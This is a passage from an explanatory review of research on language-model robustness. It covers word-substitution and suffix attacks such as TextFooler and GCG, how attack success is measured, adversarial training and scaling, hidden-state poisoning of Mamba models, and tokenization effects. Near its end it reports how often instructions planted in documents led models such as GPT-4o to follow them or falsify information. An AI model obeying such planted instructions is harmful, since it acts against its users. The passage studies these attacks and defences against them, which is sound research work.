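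Reasoning training also wasn't enough to protect open-weight models from disguised text, since all five that Golikov and colleagues tested are reasoning models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better, but they may differ from the open models in size, training data and much else. No study here compares the same model before and after reasoning training. The closest comparison comes from CRTBench, where turning up reasoning greatly helped GPT-5.4-mini but didn't change GPT-5.4's overall consistency.

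The evidence that this weakness has mostly disappeared is strongest for leading closed models on math problems with one clear answer. It is weaker for hard logic puzzles, where some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's results still changed, and for problems with impossible premises, where o4-mini usually calculated an answer anyway.

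## Are larger models harder to fool on purpose?

An attacker tries one change after another on a particular model until it answers wrongly, so an attack tests the model's worst case. In tests that use typos, rewordings or new numbers, researchers don't tailor the changes to the model.

### How an attack on a classifier works

Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks that NLP researchers commonly use. The attacks have access to a model's predictions but not its internal workings. All five, including TextFooler, find the words that matter most to a prediction and edit them until the prediction changes.

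Of the five attacks, TextFooler and PWWS replace words with near-synonyms, BAE uses BERT to suggest words that fit the context, and DeepWordBug changes individual characters. TextBugger both changes characters and substitutes words.

A program that looks up synonyms can't reliably identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. PWWS, for instance, changed "The game of billiards is also hot" to "The game of billiards is too blistering". The table shows three more attacks on MNLI examples. In each, the original statement contradicted its passage, and the model correctly labelled it a contradiction.

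| Attack | Original statement | Altered statement | Model's new answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | "I don't ever sit on my sofa and do cross-stitch" | "I don't always sit on my sofa and do cross-stitch" | Neither | Neither |
| TextFooler | "GAO recommends that the Secretary of Defense keep policy and guidance the same" | "BRED insinuated that the Department of Defends conservation polices and hints the same" | Neither | Neither |
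| DeepWordBug | "Everything is fine and I have nothing on my mind" | "EvCrything is fien and I have notying on my minkd" | Neither | Contradiction |

Only the last of these is clearly an error by the model. In the first, the passage describes someone doing cross-stitch on a sofa, which contradicts "I don't ever" but not "I don't always", so the model was right to change its answer. The altered TextFooler statement no longer makes sense.

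### What counts as a successful attack?

As a formula, the usual measure is:

old attack success rate = (inputs in *C* that the model answers differently after the attack) / (all inputs in *C*)

Here *C* is the set of inputs that the model answers correctly before the attack. The formula assumes that the attack doesn't change the right answer, so it counts the cross-stitch example as a successful attack even though the model was right both times.

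Gupta and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

- The model's new answer differs from the original right answer.
- The altered text still has the same right answer as the original.
- A detector, which is a second classifier trained to recognise attacked text, mistakes the altered text for an ordinary one.

The stricter success rate is the share of inputs in *C* that meet all three. Gupta and colleagues also report a label-altering rate, the share of inputs in *C* for which the attack changed the right answer. The defence-failure rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags as attacks. It matters because a detector that flagged every text would stop every attack but make the system useless.

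Suppose someone attacks a model on 100 inputs:

| Stage | Inputs left |
|---|---|
| All inputs | 100 |
| The model answers correctly before the attack | 90 |
| The attack changes the model's answer | 81 |
| The right answer is still the same | 45 |
| The detector misses the change | 18 |

The old success rate is 81/90, or 90%, and the stricter one is 18/90, or 20%. The attack changed the right answer for 36 inputs (81 − 45). If it didn't change the right answer for any of the other nine inputs in *C*, the label-altering rate is 36/90, or 40%. If the detector also flags 5 of the 100 original texts, the defence-failure rate is 5%.

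### Most of the reported successes disappear

Gupta and colleagues built their detector by fine-tuning BERT to tell ordinary training examples from versions that TextFooler had altered. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI examples and 0.8% of ordinary news stories, so a system using it would still work on most ordinary inputs.

Attacks on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion parameters, can look much less successful under the stricter rate. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate fell from 94.9% to 6%. DeepWordBug's rate fell the least of the five attacks on MNLI, by 51.5 points. On news stories, DeepWordBug's rate fell by 20.3 points.

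Many attacks changed which answer was correct. On MNLI, this happened about 40% of the time on average for TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, more often for BAE and less often for DeepWordBug. On news stories, the rates ranged from 11% to 32%, probably because a story's topic usually survives a few changed words, while one word can decide whether a sentence follows from another.

The detector stopped many of the rest, including attacks it had not been trained on. It caught 40% to 84% of these on MNLI and more than 75% on news stories, but it missed BAE's edits more often.

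For GPT-2, the detector probably accounts for more of the fall than the changed answers do. If TextFooler changed the right answer for 40% of the inputs, at least 55% would still count as successes without a detector. A company that used this classifier without the detector would still have a serious problem.

### Is the stricter rate too strict?

The detector was trained on TextFooler's edits, which gave it an unusual advantage against that attack. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could keep searching until an edit fooled both the model and the detector, so the 6% figure is probably too low for a determined attacker.

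This difference can be large for chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The papers that introduced the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

GPT-4's judgements are another source of error. Gupta and colleagues compared its labels with one author's and found 80% to 84% agreement on MNLI and 96% to 99% on news stories. These figures exclude examples that the author considered invalid because they were incomprehensible or could fit two labels. On MNLI, the author rejected 35% of TextFooler's examples and 17% of DeepWordBug's. GPT-4 still had to label such examples, although many of them have no right answer.

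In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the success rate of one attack on a chat model ranged from 6% to 88% depending on which language model judged the responses. The choice of judge probably affects Gupta and colleagues' results much less, because choosing one of three NLI labels is easier than judging an open-ended response.

The stricter rate can also miss real errors. TextFooler changed "They cannot restrict timing of the release of the product" to "They cannot coerce timing of the discards of the product". The original statement follows from its passage. GPT-4 labelled the altered one "neither", while the larger DeBERTa model answered "contradiction". If GPT-4 was right, the attack caused an error that the stricter rate doesn't count, because the right answer had changed.

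Newer attacks can also produce more natural text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes language models that rewrite inputs to sound natural and keep a similar meaning. The rewrites fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four classification tasks, and worked on models that the attack had not used. Even synonym swaps can be hard to notice in a long text. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people had trouble finding them in research papers after learning that someone had altered the text.

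Gupta and colleagues' results therefore show that the old success rates were too high, but they don't establish that the models are safe from attack. They also provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because each success rate is based on only 100 examples and the study's main conclusion is about how to measure attacks.

### Size helped on film reviews but not on word length

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size much more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They mainly used ten Pythia models, which Pythia's developers had trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer to turn it into a classifier, and the resulting models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

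Each Pythia model was fine-tuned on six tasks, with 20,000 examples per task. The table shows accuracy before any attack, in percent, using the lowest figure from repeated training runs.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 |
| Helpful | Which of two assistant conversations is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 |
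| Harmless | Which of two assistant conversations is less harmful | 59.4 | 68.8 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 |

The attacks added a short string to the end of the text and left the original words alone, which largely avoids the problem of changing the correct answer. In the password and word-length tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the input, so the string can't affect the right answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand.

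They used three attacks. One tries random strings, and a stronger one, BEAST, builds a string piece by piece. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to choose better strings, so it needs more access to the model than the attacks in Gupta and colleagues' study.

Size helped a great deal on the film-review task. The GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On the word-length task, size made no clear difference, even though the larger models were more accurate before the attack.

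The spam results were less regular. GCG's success rate was higher against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million, which is more than 50 times smaller. All these models were at least 98% accurate on ordinary emails, so a standard test would not have shown that the larger one was easier to fool.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and they showed no clear gain on Helpful. The differences between sizes were generally smaller than for Pythia. That may be partly because the Qwen models cover a narrower range of sizes, but Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen's huge pretraining dataset also played a part.

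Howe and colleagues gave GCG ten rounds of search on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the other tasks, to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. The rates are therefore useful for comparing model sizes within a task, but not for judging which task is most vulnerable.

They also tested Qwen2.5 chat models on refusing harmful requests, and larger models were consistently harder to attack. But these models, unlike those in the classification tasks, had been through safety training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

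### How much more does an attacker have to spend?

A success rate depends on how long the attacker searches. Howe and colleagues found that it rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack, roughly following this line:

log-odds of success = *a* × log(attack computation) + *b*

When success is rare, this means the success rate grows roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power *a*. If *a* were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need four times as much computation to double a small success rate. A lower *a* is therefore better for the defender.

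Howe and colleagues measured attack computation as a share of each model's pretraining computation so they could compare models of different sizes. Extra computation usually helped the attacker less against larger models, but there were exceptions. When BEAST attacked spam classifiers, extra computation helped more against the larger models in both families.

Larger models always took more total compute to attack, because every attack has to run the model many times. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more rounds of search to succeed. For Qwen2.5, the number of rounds was similar across sizes, so the extra compute came mainly from running a bigger network.

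Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of attack on chat models. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters increased the resources needed for a resource-intensive attack about 20-fold, but increased those needed for a less intensive one only 2.8-fold. Larger models are therefore only weakly protected by their size if an attacker can choose the less intensive method.

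### Training a model on attacks against it

Developers can also train a model on examples that fool it, which researchers call adversarial training. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, give the standard formulation. Ordinary training looks for the model *f* that minimises its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are:

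average of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

average of max *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*), taken over every change *t* in a set *T*

The set *T* contains the changes an attacker might make without changing the right answer *y*. Nobody can try them all, so developers use an attack to search for ones that make the model answer wrongly.

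Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples with GCG, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from both the pool and the original data. They then attacked the updated model in the next round. They sampled recent and difficult attacks from the pool more often, and gave GCG more search time as training went on.

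After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

A small amount of adversarial training made a large difference. On Spam, an attacker who used 0.0001% as much computation as a Pythia model's pretraining succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. The success rate fell to under 10% after adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as pretraining.

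### Fewer examples but more computation

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach the same level of robustness. But they needed more computation in total. Training on one token and running one step of the search for attacks each take computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters needs 20 rounds to reach a certain level, and a model with 10 billion needs only 4. The larger model uses a fifth as many examples, but each one takes about 100 times as much computation, so its training takes about 20 times as much in total.

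Howe and colleagues found that large and small models improved at similar rates. Where larger models started with an advantage, they kept it but did not extend it. The larger models may therefore have needed fewer examples partly because they started ahead, and not necessarily because they learned more from each one.

Computation often limits developers more than the supply of attacked examples, because a program can generate as many attacks as needed. A larger model would help more where attacked examples are scarce, for instance if people have to write them by hand.

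### Does the training work against other attacks?

A developer has to choose the changes in *T* before knowing what attackers will try. Howe and colleagues therefore trained models against one attack and tested them with another. Training against GCG also made models of all sizes more resistant to BEAST, a weaker attack.

Training against random strings gave less protection from GCG. GCG's success rate on the smallest models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models only had to learn to handle strange text at the end of an input, while larger models needed harder examples to improve further.

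Larger models did have an advantage when the string appeared in a new place. After training on strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their robustness against strings inserted 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once.

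Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found larger gaps between kinds of attack. They studied models that score texts, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. In one test, an attacker edited an irrelevant passage step by step to try to make it rank first. In another, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and checked whether its score rose, which should not happen.

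The table shows results for a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters. For the edits, a higher number means the attack took longer, and for inserted sentences, a lower percentage is better.

| Training | Typos and simple word edits, average steps | Word swaps chosen with access to the model, average steps | Inserted sentences that raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 62 | 21.1% |
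| Typos and simple word edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Chosen word swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Several methods combined | 273 | 151 | 0.3% |

Training on edits did nothing to protect the model from inserted sentences, and training on inserted text made it slightly easier to fool with edits. Combining the methods worked best overall and slightly improved the model's ordinary search results.

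Even after the combined training, most attacks still succeeded but took longer. With up to 512 steps, attacks using typos and simple word edits succeeded 81% of the time, and attacks using chosen word swaps succeeded 94.5% of the time. Tamber and colleagues warn that a shorter search would have made these models look much more robust than they are.

They also tested reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training. The combined training again generally gave the most robust model. Unlike with the reranker, training on inserted text also helped against edits. Attacks using typos and simple word edits took 163 steps on average, up from 98 without adversarial training.

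### When both sides spend more

An attacker and a defender can both buy more computation. To find out who gains, Howe and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to spend to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie close to a straight line. If the line has slope *s*, then:

attack computation needed = *k* × (training computation)^*s*

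The constant *k* depends on the model and the task. If the defender doubles the training, the attacker needs twice as much effort to keep the same success rate when the slope is 1, and less than twice as much when it is below 1.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the defender doubles the computation used for training, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much computation as before (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41) to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their computation will therefore succeed more often. The defender would have to quadruple the training computation to double the computation the attacker needs.

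Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size they studied, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, because attacks took more compute relative to the training that protected the models. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from simple classification tasks.

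The slope shows how the compute needed by each side grows, but not which side uses more today. The two amounts also cover different things, because the defender trains the model once, while Howe and colleagues calculated the attacker's compute for a single input. A spammer who needs a new string for every email would use that much compute each time, but one who finds a string that works on many emails would use much less per email.

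Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is a slow way to find training examples, and that faster methods might shift the balance towards the defender. Developers can add other defences, such as filters that check a model's input and output.

Filtering out text to which a language model assigns very low probability worked poorly in a small test. BEAST's strings raised the highest improbability score in only 2 of 21 examples, because ordinary emails and conversations already contained very improbable passages. A filter strict enough to catch the attacks would also have rejected many ordinary texts.

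### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer commercial models can be much harder to mislead than small open ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether models would follow instructions planted in documents. On average, the planted instructions worked 84% to 90% of the time on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 56% of the time on GPT-4o, and 11% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.

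But an average can hide a weakness to one type of attack. Attempts to make GPT-4o falsify information succeeded every time. Four types of attack each worked on Claude Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have worked much more often to bring the average up to 11%. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in training and developers haven't published the sizes of the commercial ones.

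Longer reasoning often makes a model more resistant to attack. Zaremba and colleagues found this for two early OpenAI reasoning models, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found it for smaller open ones. The benefit is clearest when the task has unambiguous rules, and it can disappear or reverse if the attacker can see the reasoning.

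Some newer models are also exceptions. In *RedPhys* (2026), which tests models that interpret images of physical scenes, turning on reasoning raised the success rate of planted instructions against a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 55% to 67%. Some newer designs reason in internal numbers instead of written words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all eight such models it tested lost at least 80% of their original accuracy under attack.

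## Why does size leave gaps, and what else makes a model robust?

Adversarial training gives a model many examples on which its shortcuts fail. Ordinary training data contains few such examples, so relying on a shortcut barely increases a model's training loss, whatever its size. This may be the main reason why larger models still have gaps in their robustness.

In MNLI, for example, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 training pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*). McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched words more strictly. A model that misjudged all 727 would lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on MNLI's 393,000 training pairs.

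### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues studied why pretrained models do better on HANS than other models, even though both learn the task from the same data. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, along with a BERT model without pretraining. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but learned from ten times as much text. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

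| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not pretrained | 110M | none | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 124M | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

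Tripling BERT's size raised its HANS score by 9 points, and using ten times as much pretraining text raised it by almost 12. On PAWS-QQP, neither change brought any model up to 50%. Average accuracy can also rise without progress on the hardest cases. Pretraining raised BERT's accuracy on ordinary QQP question pairs by 8 points, but its accuracy on PAWS-QQP fell by more than 4.

Tu and colleagues tested whether the gains on HANS came from rare counterexamples by removing MNLI pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with the pairs with the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, like models with no pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs didn't have this effect. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others, so a larger model with more pretraining may need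 fewer counterexamples, though it still needs some.

This experiment removed about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clear counterexamples, so it can't show that those 727 were decisive. A test on QQP is more precise. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with three NLI datasets, which raised its PAWS-QQP score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 QQP pairs that have the same words but different meanings lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Fewer than one in a thousand training examples therefore accounted for most of the gain.

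### Which counterexamples, and for how long?

The supply of counterexamples may also explain why the best models in Gupta and colleagues' study nearly solved the "lexical overlap" part of HANS but reached only about 70% on the other two parts. About 85% of the 727 counterexample pairs in MNLI are of the "lexical overlap" kind, and few match the "subsequence" or "constituent" kinds. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, showed a similar pattern, scoring 88.5% on "lexical overlap", 70.0% on "constituent" and 63.9% on "subsequence".

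Some patterns also take more examples to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on 11,990 HANS pairs, all of them soon reached 100% accuracy, but with the same number of PAWS-QQP pairs, they had difficulty reaching 90%. PAWS sentences average about 21 words, compared with 9 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar.

The length of fine-tuning matters too. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops when the standard score levels off will therefore stop too early for the rare cases. Gupta and colleagues trained all 19 of their models for three passes, after finding in preliminary experiments that this was enough. Some of the failures they report might have shrunk with longer training, although the BERT model that Tu and colleagues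 tested was much smaller.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models learn better from rare examples but do not extend what they learn to patterns missing from the training data. That was a fair summary of fine-tuned models in 2020, but it fits prompted models less well. GPT-4o got 88% of HANS right from eight worked examples, without any fine-tuning on MNLI, so it must have learned the relevant distinctions in pretraining. Gemini lost accuracy after Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI, which suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can partly undo such learning.

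Larger models can still learn misleading patterns from their training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters after further training on data with such patterns. On one instruction-following task, the researchers used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. As the share of misleading data rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% for the largest model and from 37.4% to 35.8% for the smallest. With ordinary fine-tuning at the 90% level, the largest model scored 31.4%, slightly below the smallest at 33.8%. These differences are small, but they are no evidence that a model 23 times larger resists the pattern better.

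### A theory that favours larger models

There is also a theoretical case for size. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies how well a simplified transformer learns from solved examples in its prompt when the tasks differ from those in its pretraining. In each task, the model has to predict a number from *d* input features. The number depends on hidden weights that differ from task to task, and the model has to work them out from the *N* examples in the prompt.

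They allow an adversary to choose any new distribution of tasks within a distance *ρ* of the expected one. Here *ρ* is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the tasks have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The worst-case error then has this limit:

worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + *C*₁*ρ*√(*d*/*m*) + *C*₂*ρ*²/√*N* + a small term

Here *m* is the width of each attention head, a component that a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other. *C*₁ and *C*₂ do not depend on *ρ*, *m* or *N*. A wider head shrinks the first penalty, and more examples shrink the second.

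If the first penalty is the main one, the shift that a model can tolerate grows with √*m*, so widening the heads from 64 to 256 would double it. But the second penalty doesn't depend on *m*. With a fixed number of examples, the tolerance that the formula guarantees therefore levels off as the heads widen. To keep the error at its ordinary level, the number of extra examples in the prompt must grow with *ρ*², so a shift twice as large requires four times as many.

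The result depends on strong assumptions. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simpler form than real language models use, and none of a transformer's other processing layers. The hidden weights and the inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. Pretraining has found the best possible parameters, so the model's predictions match those of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that pulls the weights towards zero.

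Zhang and colleagues checked the main derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but the link to size is partly an assumption. The limit they derive for how strongly the predictions react to a change of task doesn't contain *m*. The factor √(*d*/*m*) comes from a further assumption about how that sensitivity scales with the width of the heads.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with widths from 4 to 1,024, using data they had deliberately made less regular than the theory requires. The tolerated shift grew with *m* to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Wider heads also needed fewer extra examples, with the number falling from about 1,195*ρ*² at a width of 16 to 675*ρ*² at 256.

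### A partial check on 21 real models

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained models from five families, with 0.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. In the main task, each model read a few labelled examples and then labelled texts as safe or unsafe. The researchers mislabelled some of the examples and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still scored above 70%.

With eight examples, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the 1.5-billion version and 0.59 for the 3-billion one. Heads in the 1.5-billion model are twice as wide as in the 0.5-billion one (128 compared with 64). The theory predicts that this should multiply the tolerance by about 1.41, but it rose by a factor of only 1.16. The 3-billion and 7-billion models have heads of the same width, and with four examples the smaller one did slightly better (0.60 compared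 with 0.57). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its extra layers. In another family, though, a model with twice as many layers did worse (0.20 compared with 0.30).

Some of these values are hard to interpret because the experiment flipped at most half the labels, yet several reported shares are above 0.5. Once half the labels are wrong, the examples no longer show which answer is right, so a model that still scores 70% must be using knowledge from its training instead of learning from the prompt.

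The models' accuracy with correct labels was closely correlated with the share of wrong labels they tolerated (0.90, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a model that scores below 70% with correct labels, as all the BLOOM and OPT models did, can't stay above 70% with wrong ones. The correlation therefore shows that more capable models started further above 70%, but not that their accuracy fell less.

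### Do some architectures do better?

Gupta and colleagues' results seem at first to favour the encoder-decoder design. In twelve of their pairings, the model with the smallest drop scored over 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points. That model was a version of the encoder-decoder T5 in eight pairings, an encoder-only model in three and GPT-2 in one.

But the largest T5 is far larger than any of the encoder-only models. OPT is similar in size to the largest T5 and is not among the twelve, but it was pretrained without the labelled tasks that T5's pretraining included. T5's design may therefore not be the cause.

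Studies can also differ in how models give their answers. For reading comprehension, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-2 and OPT write out the answer. Awadalla and colleagues had all three architectures mark the answer's place in the passage, and found them equally robust. Models with the same architecture can also differ widely. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, for example, are almost 12 points apart on HANS. A fair test of architecture would need models of the same size trained on the same text.

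### Models with a fixed-size memory

Such a matched pair exists for a newer kind of network, the state-space model. A transformer can look back at every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. A state-space model, such as Mamba, reads the text in order and updates a fixed-size summary at each step. This takes less computation, but once the model overwrites part of the summary, it can't go back to the text to recover what was lost.

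In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) showed that certain short inputs cause this kind of forgetting. They gave models summaries of research papers, then one of these inputs, then unrelated summaries, and finally true-or-false questions about the first papers. They compared Mamba and Pythia models that each had 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. They also tested SmolLM3, a newer transformer of similar size, and Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers.

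Their score is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result:

skill score = (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, from 0.242 to about 0.09. That is equivalent to ordinary accuracy falling from about 62% to 55%, so Mamba was poor at the task even before the attack. Reminding the model to focus on the relevant papers made the drop smaller, from 0.275 to about 0.17.

Pythia is a weak comparison despite the matched training, because it scored only 0.033 without an attack, so its score could hardly fall. SmolLM3 is more informative because it scored 1.000 without an attack and never dropped below 0.98 under attack. Jamba also stayed above 0.99 on the same inputs, but it collapsed on some inputs built with access to the internals of a Mamba-type model. Its attention layers therefore give only partial protection. The weakness comes from the fixed-size memory, so a larger model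 with the same kind of memory could still have it.

### Letters or word pieces?

How a model divides text into units also affects its robustness. Most language models read tokens, and a typo can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. The same typo makes only a small change to the input of a model that reads bytes, roughly one per letter in English.

*MambaByte* (Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using Mamba models with about a billion parameters each and similar training computation. Because the models share a basic design, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the input. Their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was almost equal on clean books, at 33.9 for word pieces and 33.0 for bytes. The table shows how much it rose on corrupted text.

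| Change to the characters | Rise with word pieces | Rise with bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% dropped | 16.9 | 8.5 |
| 30% dropped | 213.2 | 31.7 |
| 5% swapped | 29.0 | 9.3 |
| 30% swapped | 630.6 | 28.7 |
| 30% repeated | 28.4 | 26.6 |
| Random capitals | 20.8 | 7.7 |

Reading bytes helped a lot with dropped and swapped letters but hardly at all with repeated ones. The experiment measured only how well the models predict text, so a byte-level model may not have the same advantage when it answers questions.

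Byte-level models also have to process much longer sequences and generate their output one byte at a time, which is slow. Wang and colleagues made generation 2.6 times faster, about as fast as an ordinary Mamba model, by having a smaller word-piece model draft the text and the byte-level model check it.

### The same text in unfamiliar pieces

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on its tokens without changing any letters in the text. A word can usually be split into valid tokens in many ways, but a model's software always uses the same split. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on randomly chosen splits of the same text, using six tasks and 27 languages.

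On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its original accuracy, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. English was fairly stable, as earlier work had found. Accuracy usually fell further as the splits became finer. Longer input doesn't explain the losses, because most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with about as many tokens as the usual split.

They also compared three sizes of Qwen3 on MLQA (questions about passages) and MGSM (school math problems). The point losses in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying the average score by the average relative loss.

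| Model | MLQA score | Relative loss | Loss in points | MGSM score | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 47.6 | 14.65% | 7.0 | 44.3 | 21.09% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 58.1 | 12.00% | 7.0 | 45.9 | 19.95% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 65.3 | 10.84% | 7.1 | 45.3 | 16.21% | 7.3 |

On MLQA, models of every size lost about 7 points. The relative loss fell from 14.65% to 10.84% as the model grew only because the larger models started from a higher score. The math results on MGSM are better evidence that size helps, since the starting scores were nearly equal and the largest model lost 2 points less than the smallest. Ghosh and Jyothi see most of the benefit between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. That is true of the relative loss on MLQA, but on MGSM most of the benefit came between 8 billion and 14 billion.

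Model family made a larger difference. At the same size, Llama lost about twice as much as Qwen, and this gap was larger than the one between Qwen's smallest and largest versions. Ghosh and Jyothi couldn't determine how much of the gap between Llama and Qwen comes from their vocabularies and how much from their training data.

Users never choose how software splits their text, so random splits are less common than typos. Random splits can happen when a developer changes a model's vocabulary after pretraining, for example to support another language.

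### Does better training data close the gaps?

If missing counterexamples cause many of the failures, better data should help more than extra parameters. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training the largest T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset that people made by revising and labelling examples written by GPT-3. The model scored 78.3% on the WANLI test set and did not break on any part of HANS. It also held up on two sets derived from SNLI. One contains pairs that people edited to change the answer, and the other leaves out pairs that a model can solve from the second sentence alone.

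The result is promising, but 78.3% is below the 85% that Gupta and colleagues otherwise required before testing a model on challenge sets. The best models trained on older data had already scored 82.9% and 85.5% on the two SNLI sets, so a model that stayed at 78% on those sets would be less accurate. The gain is clearest on the two parts of HANS that models trained on older data had not solved.

Developers increasingly train language models on data that other models wrote and no human revised, and such data might repeat the shortcuts of the models that wrote it. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned one copy to write pairs in MNLI's style. They then trained another copy on 0 to 391,722 real pairs, followed by up to 73,080 of the generated ones.

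The expected rise in MNLI scores and fall in HANS scores appeared clearly in only one of the six starting conditions, the one with 20,000 real pairs. HANS scores also fell noticeably for the model that had seen all the real data, but not steadily enough to draw a conclusion. In most conditions, adding real pairs raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than adding synthetic pairs.

The makeup of the synthetic data may explain why it did so little damage. Among pairs with complete word overlap, the second sentence followed from the first in 92% of synthetic pairs and 90% of real ones, so the shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the synthetic data. Among pairs whose second sentence didn't follow, counterexamples to the shortcut were about twice as common in the synthetic data as in the real data.

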